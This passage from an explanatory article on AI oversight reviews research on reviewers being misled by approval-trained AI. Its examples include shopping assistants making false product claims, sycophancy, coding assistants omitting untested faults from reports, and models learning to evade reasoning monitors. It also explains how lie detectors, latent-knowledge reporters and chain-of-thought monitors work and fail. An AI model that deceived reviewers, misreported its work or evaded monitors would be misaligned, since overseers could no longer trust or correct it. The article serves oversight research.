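These features are linked to difficulty, but the researchers did not test whether readers understood the texts. Not every new model writes less readably than the last. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower on these features than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the 95% intervals did not overlap.

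Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards correct answers and limits length, since a model can then gain by packing more into fewer words. They tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, which had to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. It earned a point for a correct sentence and lost λ points for each token. Many sentences had a longer and a shorter form, such as "the book that the professor wrote" and "the book the professor wrote". If the short form saves Δ tokens and training reaches its optimum, then

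log( odds of the short form after training / odds before ) = λΔ / β

where β is again the price of moving away from the starting model. With λ at 0.1 and β at 0.04, saving one token multiplies the odds by about 12. A model that left out "that" half the time would then leave it out 92% of the time. With λ at 0.01, the figure would be 56%. When the researchers set β to zero, the model left out "that" more than 98% of the time at every penalty they tried, whereas people choose between the two forms according to context.

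The habit spread to other phrases with an optional "that", such as "sure that" and "so that". It spread to only one of four other constructions, and only when β was zero. In that case, the model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house". A length penalty could therefore explain why models drop optional words, but this experiment doesn't explain their odd verbs or show that any of the nine models was trained with one. By contrast, the model that Kirchner and colleagues trained for correct answers moved towards longer solutions. Rewarding correct answers doesn't determine the style, so other pressures in training can make the writing shorter or longer.

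Examples of human work can supply one such pressure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained models to fix faulty programs with the reward

reward = c × D

where c is 1 if the fix passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, and D is a second model's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the fix. The second model keeps learning to tell human fixes from the trained model's. With the tests as the only reward, the model tended to rewrite whole programs, although its instructions told it not to. With the combined reward, it raised its accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as with tests alone, and its changes stayed about as small as people's.

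A small change takes less time to review than a new program. But D measures how human a fix looks, so it still rewards appearance. The online shop's faulty repair passed every test, and it could also have been short and conventional. This reward would have given the assistant no reason to handle payments that were sent again, or to mention that it hadn't.

### Asking for the rating later

Many useful messages, such as advice on which television to buy, cannot be checked by a program. For these cases, *RLHS*, a 2025 paper by the group that trained the shopping assistants, proposes hindsight simulation. A simulated customer chooses a product, sees a simulated outcome of the purchase, and only then gives a rating. The paper reports that assistants trained this way served customers better than assistants trained on immediate ratings, including in a study with people.

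An invented example shows why the delay matters. A third of a shop's televisions have 8K resolution, and every customer wants it. Customers rate a conversation 5 if the assistant says a television has 8K and 2 if it says the television doesn't. After delivery, customers who got 8K still give 5, those who were misled give 1, and those who heard the truth and bought something else give 3.

| The assistant | Average rating at once | Average rating after delivery |
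|---|---|---|
| always says the set has 8K | 5 | 2.3 |
| tells the truth | 3 | 3.7 |

Training on immediate ratings favours the false claim, and training on later ratings favours the truth. In practice, perhaps only a share s of customers will notice what they bought before they rate it. When a set lacks 8K, a false claim then gets an average rating of 5 − 4s and the truth gets 2 + s, so the false claim is rated higher as long as s is below 60%. Later ratings therefore protect best against failures that show up quickly and clearly. The shop might hear about a second charge weeks after the assistant's report and have no way to connect the two. Someone whose chatbot assured them they were right in a quarrel may never find out that they were wrong.

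Simulation avoids the wait, but it needs a source for the outcomes. For televisions, the product table provides the facts. The 2025 paper argues that outcomes based on the system's own beliefs about the world would also work. That could discourage a system from saying things it doesn't believe, which the shopping assistants did, but it can't correct an honest mistake. If the coding assistant wrongly believes that its fix handles re-sent payments, its simulation will show customers paying once, and the manager will approve. Even a well-informed rating is still approval, and it records whether the customer is satisfied with the result rather than what she learned from the message.

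### Scoring the reader's beliefs

Developers can reward understanding more directly by asking the reader a question and marking her answer. She states how confident she is that a claim is true, and the system's reward depends on whether she is right. A common way to mark such answers is the logarithmic score. If her confidence is q, the score is log q when the claim is true and log(1 − q) when it is false, using natural logarithms. The best possible score is 0, which she gets when she is completely confident and right.

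If claims like this one are true with probability p, the average score is

p · log q + (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

Suppose the system is right 70% of the time. A message that leaves the reader 90% sure scores 0.7 × (−0.105) + 0.3 × (−2.303), or −0.76 on average. A message that leaves her 70% sure scores −0.61, the best possible average, because the average is always highest when the reader's confidence matches how often the system is right. With no message and a guess of 50%, she would have scored −0.69. The overconfident message is therefore worse than no message, although she might well have rated it above the one that left her 70% sure.

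Besides calibration, the logarithmic score rewards a reader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the rest, which again averages 70%. If its messages make clear which kind of question it is answering, and the reader sets her confidence to 95% or 45% accordingly, her average score rises from −0.61 to −0.44.

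This reward would also remove the advantage that misleading labels had in the earlier example, where 30% of the outputs were right and the reviewer had to be 50% confident to approve.

| How the system labels its outputs | Approval | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0% | −0.61 |
| "Looks right" on all right outputs and 3 in 7 wrong ones | 60% | −0.42 |
| "Looks right" on right outputs only | 30% | 0 |

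The misleading rule gets the most approval, but the honest rule scores best. These figures assume that the reviewer knows the rule. If she believes an answer labeled "looks right" has an 80% chance of being right whatever the system does, putting that label on everything still gets full approval but scores −1.19. Honest labels would score about −0.07 if she were also certain that every answer labeled "looks wrong" was wrong. The reviewer doesn't have to notice that the system is misleading her, because someone who knows the right answers scores her beliefs.

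Band and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, rewarded a language model for writing passages that lead readers to good forecasts. A reader uses each passage to give probabilities for the possible answers to a related question. Collecting enough forecasts from people would have cost too much, so the researchers trained the model with simulated readers. They then tested the passages on people, whose forecasts were better calibrated with these passages than with those from comparison models. The forecasts were also about as accurate as those based on passages from models trained for factual accuracy, or more so. The improvement in calibration carried over to scientific questions unlike those in training and to biographies, although the evidence for biographies came from a simulated evaluation.

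Listener-aware training works on single answers. In *LACIE*, published in 2024, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal had a second model play a listener who accepts or rejects an answer based on how confident it sounds. Training then favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected. A model trained this way should sound sure only when it is likely to be right. In a test after this training, people accepted fewer of the model's wrong answers and about as many of its right ones. Wen and colleagues found the opposite after training on ratings.

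### What a reader's score can miss

Each of these experiments needed questions with known answers. For a new problem in medicine or software, nobody can check whether the reader's beliefs are correct when the system writes its message. Developers therefore have to train on problems that are already solved and hope that the system's habits carry over to new ones. Kirchner and colleagues also assumed this but could not test it, because they used only one set of mathematics problems.

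A good score also doesn't mean that the reader could find an error. If a system is right 95% of the time and writes only its answer, such as "the answer is 5", a reader who knows its record can be 95% sure of each answer and score −0.20 on average. Her beliefs are mostly true and well calibrated, but she can't tell which answers are wrong. The prover-verifier game addresses this weakness by rewarding solutions that somebody can check, though some accuracy is lost. A developer who wants readers to be able to predict the system's behaviour would need to ask them about that instead, as in tests of simulatability.

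A simulated reader can differ from a real one, just as a reward model can differ from a human reviewer. Suppose the simulated reader takes "probably" to mean 90%, and the system learns to write it when it is right 90% of the time. A person who takes the word to mean 70% will then score −0.44 on average, compared with −0.33 for the simulated reader. This gap is far less harmful than a false report, but stronger training may lead the system to exploit larger gaps, as happened with reward models. Testing on real people, as Band and colleagues did, can show whether this has happened.

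The reader's score covers only the questions somebody thought to ask, and this limit is the hardest to remove. Suppose two people read different reports on the payment fix, and only one report mentions that nobody tested resent payments. Both readers are 95% sure that the fix handles double clicks, and both score −0.05 on that question. They are then asked whether it also handles resent payments, which it doesn't. The reader of the vague report is 90% sure that it does and scores −2.30, while the other is 95% sure that it doesn't and scores −0.05. If the developers ask only about double clicks, the two reports earn the same score, so training doesn't favor the honest one. To ask about resent payments, the developers must already suspect a problem there, and then they could have tested for it. Questions about known faults may still teach a system to report unknown ones, but only if it can't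 predict which faults the questions will cover.

Few trials have involved people, and most of those described here date from 2024. In 2026, Kim and Lee, Roytburg and colleagues, and Clark and colleagues measured models or text but did not test what anyone understood. The recent experiments with pension advice and exam answers tested human readers, but the researchers did not train a model on the results. To compare the two rewards directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on readers' approval and another on how well readers answered questions. New readers would then answer questions that had not been used to train either copy.

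## What does this mean for people who supervise AI systems?

Supervisors already review the work of AI systems trained partly on human approval. When such a system misleads them, whether that counts as deception depends on how they define deception. The choice of a method for catching it also depends on that definition.

### Does a system that misleads its reviewers deceive them?

In everyday use, deceiving someone requires intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* quotes a dictionary that defines lying as making a false statement "with the intention to deceive". According to the entry, this definition has numerous problems and no definition is universally accepted. Fallis and Lewis (2017) point out in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that the traditional analysis of deception also requires intention, which excludes much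 of the animal kingdom. Fireflies and butterflies have evolved to mislead predators or prey without intending to. Several researchers therefore call a misleading signal deceptive if it benefits the sender.

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) similarly define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve some outcome other than the truth. A system can do this without literally having beliefs or goals, and they count sycophancy as an example. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also sets mental states aside. By this standard, a system deceives its reviewers if it regularly misleads them because their false beliefs earned it approval in training. Deceptive inflation, which is behaviour that makes a reviewer overestimate a system's work, also requires no intention.

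Martínez argues in *Deception as Cooperation* that definitions this broad count some perfectly cooperative communication as deceptive. Rounding "nearly all payments go through" up to "payments work" in a report might be an example, if the manager prefers the short version even though it may occasionally leave them with a false belief.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, keep intention in the definition of deception and borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and can't stop doing so. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably following a habit rather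 than bluffing as the poker player does.

A third approach requires evidence of what a model believes, but not of what it intends. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence of belief. The conversation may contain the truth, for example in the output of a tool. The model may give a different answer once the researchers remove some pressure to lie. Or the model may have gone through training in which it could do well only by learning the truth.

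The three definitions classify the cases from earlier experiments differently.

| Case | Causes false beliefs that pay | States what it believes to be false | Intends the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot puts its hand between the object and the camera | Yes | No, it states nothing | Nothing suggests so |
| A shopping assistant claims a feature that its product table rules out | Yes | Yes, the table contradicts it | Unknown |
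| An assistant praises a fund's past returns and omits its risks | Yes | No, each statement is true | Unknown |
| A model that has read only the start of a story defends a wrong answer | Yes | Only if it believes the other answer | Unknown |

A supervisor who uses the broad definition can ignore the last two columns and only needs to ask readers questions with known answers, to see whether the system's messages leave them with false beliefs. To catch claims the model believes are false, a supervisor needs evidence of its beliefs, which might come from its internal activity or its chain of thought. A detector built for this probably won't catch the fund's missing risks, although misleading truths like this increased most when Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants on satisfaction. It will probably also miss a model that has come to believe its own pleasing claims. A supervisor looking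 for intention also has to vary the situation, as with the dog.

Smith and colleagues leave sycophancy out of their definition because developers can measure it from behaviour and then change the training, whereas a system that deceives strategically might work against the tests. That division of labour seems right, but it assumes that developers do measure sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025.

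### Can a detector find the lie inside the model?

The probe that Wen and colleagues tried on their RLHF-trained model did little better than guessing. Later studies have tested detectors on models that more clearly believe the opposite of what they say. For *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving trained 13 such models at the UK's AI Security Institute. One of them believes its user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but when asked, it denies having any idea of the user's gender.

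Three of the detectors did not read the chain of thought. When the researchers told ordinary versions of the models to lie, these detectors had median balanced accuracies of 81% to 85%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 50%. On the models with hidden beliefs, their accuracies fell to 50% to 65%. A language model that read the chain of thought reached 82%, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

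Four months later, *Telling FIBS* reported that larger probes, trained on about 153,000 varied transcripts, worked well in the setting where these detectors had failed. In one test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the reasoning removed, a probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

That is a large improvement, but researchers had deliberately given these models something to hide. Training on ratings may instead teach a system to make pleasing claims without believing anything that contradicts them, and then a probe would have no lie to find. Supervisors who use such a probe still need to test what readers believe.

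### Asking the system what it knows

A system that knows something its reviewer can't see might report it if training rewarded the right answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is harder than it sounds, using the example of an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault.

1. A model called the predictor learns what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions.
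2. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow.
3. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake. The video would look perfect, but the predictor could forecast it correctly only if the swap figured somewhere in its calculations.
4. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"
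5. They train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer, and then rely on it where people can't tell.

Training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A "direct translator" reports the predictor's conclusions in human terms. A "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens in the vault | What people believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
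|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | It is there | It is there | It is there |
| A clumsy thief takes it on camera | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A skilled thief leaves a fake | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

Only cases like the first two can enter the training data, because nobody could label the third correctly. Both reporters therefore get perfect scores, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish between them. A developer would find out which one training had produced only when a case like the third arose in real use.

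Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training cases, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator only 990, so training favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside to show that the problem exists without them, but earlier experiments on false positives found many in ratings of chatbots.

The translator, which reports truthfully, may still be easier to learn than the simulator. The simulator needs a full model of how people reason about the world, while the translator only has to identify which parts of the predictor's state correspond to ideas such as "diamond". The developers could therefore penalise complexity and hope that training produces the translator.

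The counterexample is a predictor that represents the world very differently from people. Suppose specifying the simulator takes 1,000 units of description, a number that depends on people and not on the predictor. If the predictor represents solid objects, the translator might take 100 units. If it represents only atoms, the translator also has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond on a pedestal and might take 1,500, so the penalty would select the simulator.

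Christiano and colleagues see more hope in penalising computing time. The simulator has to reconstruct a person's reasoning to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. The translator could lose this advantage if the training questions need only easy reasoning, but the researchers could not rule out that a well-chosen set of questions would make honesty the strategy that takes less computing time.

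They reject a method as soon as they can describe one possible system on which it would fail, however unlikely. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, not that it would fail in practice. Christiano put the chance that some method works even in the worst case at about 50%.

The Alignment Research Center, where they worked, later offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes for ideas that survived every counterexample listed until then. One winner suggested penalising a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world has barely changed. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt. The simulator's answer is that the diamond is gone until the screen moves too fast to appear on the video, when the answer suddenly changes to safe. The Center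 replied that a predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting "not" would then barely change its internal state but would describe a very different world, so the truthful reporter's answers would also seem to change abruptly.

Even if a system answers checkable questions well, a supervisor can't infer that it will be honest about questions that can't be checked. A trusted person can partly remedy this by secretly tampering with the vault and then labelling what happened. Such cases penalise a reporter that copies an ordinary observer's beliefs. But they cover only tricks people can think of, and a system might find others.

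### When help makes reviewers more accurate

Another approach is to use AI to improve reviewers' judgement. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. But the models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques, which is a practical version of the reporter problem.

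McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, also at OpenAI, extended the method to programming in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their critic models caught more bugs than people paid to review code, but they also raised false alarms. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms. A false alarm can lead a reviewer to reject good work, so an evaluation of critics has to count false alarms as well as missed bugs.

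Debate has two AI systems argue against each other. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. The judges knew that one of the two answers was correct, but a supervisor reviewing a repair or a research plan has no such guarantee.

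Christiano and colleagues argue that even perfectly honest assistants might not enable people to understand everything an AI system knows, because training a system to know something can take fewer resources than explaining it. They compare a model that predicts how a protein folds with one that can also explain why. If producing the explanation takes far more resources, developers who insist on it will fall behind those who don't.

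Results from more recent experiments with people are less encouraging for one-sided help. In the 2026 study by Palod and colleagues, the one-sided arguments that readers liked best did not help them reject more wrong answers. In the older study by Wen and colleagues, reviewers became more confident in their mistakes, so a supervisor who asked reviewers only how confident they felt would have missed the decline in accuracy.

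A false verdict can mislead people more when it comes with an explanation. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people judged whether 20 headlines or trivia statements were true, saw an AI system's verdict with or without an explanation, and could then revise their ratings. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations did, and more than false verdicts without explanations. People found explanations less credible when the reasoning didn't support the conclusion. Neither a reflective thinking style nor trust in AI reliably protected participants.

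Danry and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on food choices that limited people's access to an AI system's recommendations so that they had to think for themselves. Participants relied on the system less but found the procedure more demanding. If developers chose forms of help by users' ratings, they might therefore reject one that works.

A lie detector can also send the answers that most need checking to the best reviewers. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated reviewers in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. A cheap reviewer chose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time. When the detector flagged a lie, an expert reviewed the answer instead and chose the lie 12% of the time. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of the answers from a trained model with 1 billion parameters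 and still made up 14% of those from one with 405 billion.

The arrangement also depends on the detector having been trained on similar material. When it wasn't, it flagged so many honest answers that it was impractical to use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are lies and the detector catches 99 of them. If it also flags 3% of the honest answers, the experts have 126 answers to read. If it flags half of the honest answers, they have 549 to read and spend most of their time on honest ones.

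Before adopting any of these methods, a supervisor can have reviewers check work with known faults, both with and without the help, and compare the faults they miss and the good work they reject in each case. Reviewers' opinions of the help can't replace that test.

### Why developers avoid rewarding the look of a chain of thought

Reviewers, or other AI models working for them, can also read a system's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that this can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than looking at actions and final answers alone. In the online shop, the assistant might reason that nobody has tested re-sent payments and then leave this out of its report. A supervisor who read the reasoning as well as the report would ask for another test before approving the fix.

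This evidence is valuable because the assistant didn't write its reasoning to please anyone. If graders scored the chain of thought for how good it looked, training would shape it to win approval, just as it shapes the assistant's messages. The remark about re-sent payments could disappear while the faulty report stayed the same. Researchers have found that models trained against a monitor can learn to avoid detection while keeping the behaviour the monitor was meant to catch. Developers therefore try to reward the result without scoring the reasoning.

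Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training runs for recent OpenAI models in which graders were accidentally shown the models' chains of thought. The graders were language models whose scores influenced the reward. OpenAI looked for damage to its ability to monitor the reasoning and was less concerned afterwards. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety independently of OpenAI, mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

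OpenAI has since published datasets and code for measuring how well a monitor can use a model's chain of thought, along with results for several of its models from o3 to GPT-5.4. Repeating the same tests on each new model can show whether the chain of thought is becoming less useful to monitors. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was also expanding its monitoring of reasoning. The expanded system adds classifiers that analyze a model's internal activity, so it doesn't depend on the written reasoning alone.

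In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the graders in its training do not see the chain of thought, and that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor. Both can be true because not showing the reasoning to graders removes only one of the pressures on it. The mathematics model that Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only for correct answers also became very hard to follow, although nobody had rewarded it for hiding anything.

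Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. No public source shows that training on ratings caused this failure or made GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI would have to compare versions of the models trained with and without ratings to establish either claim.
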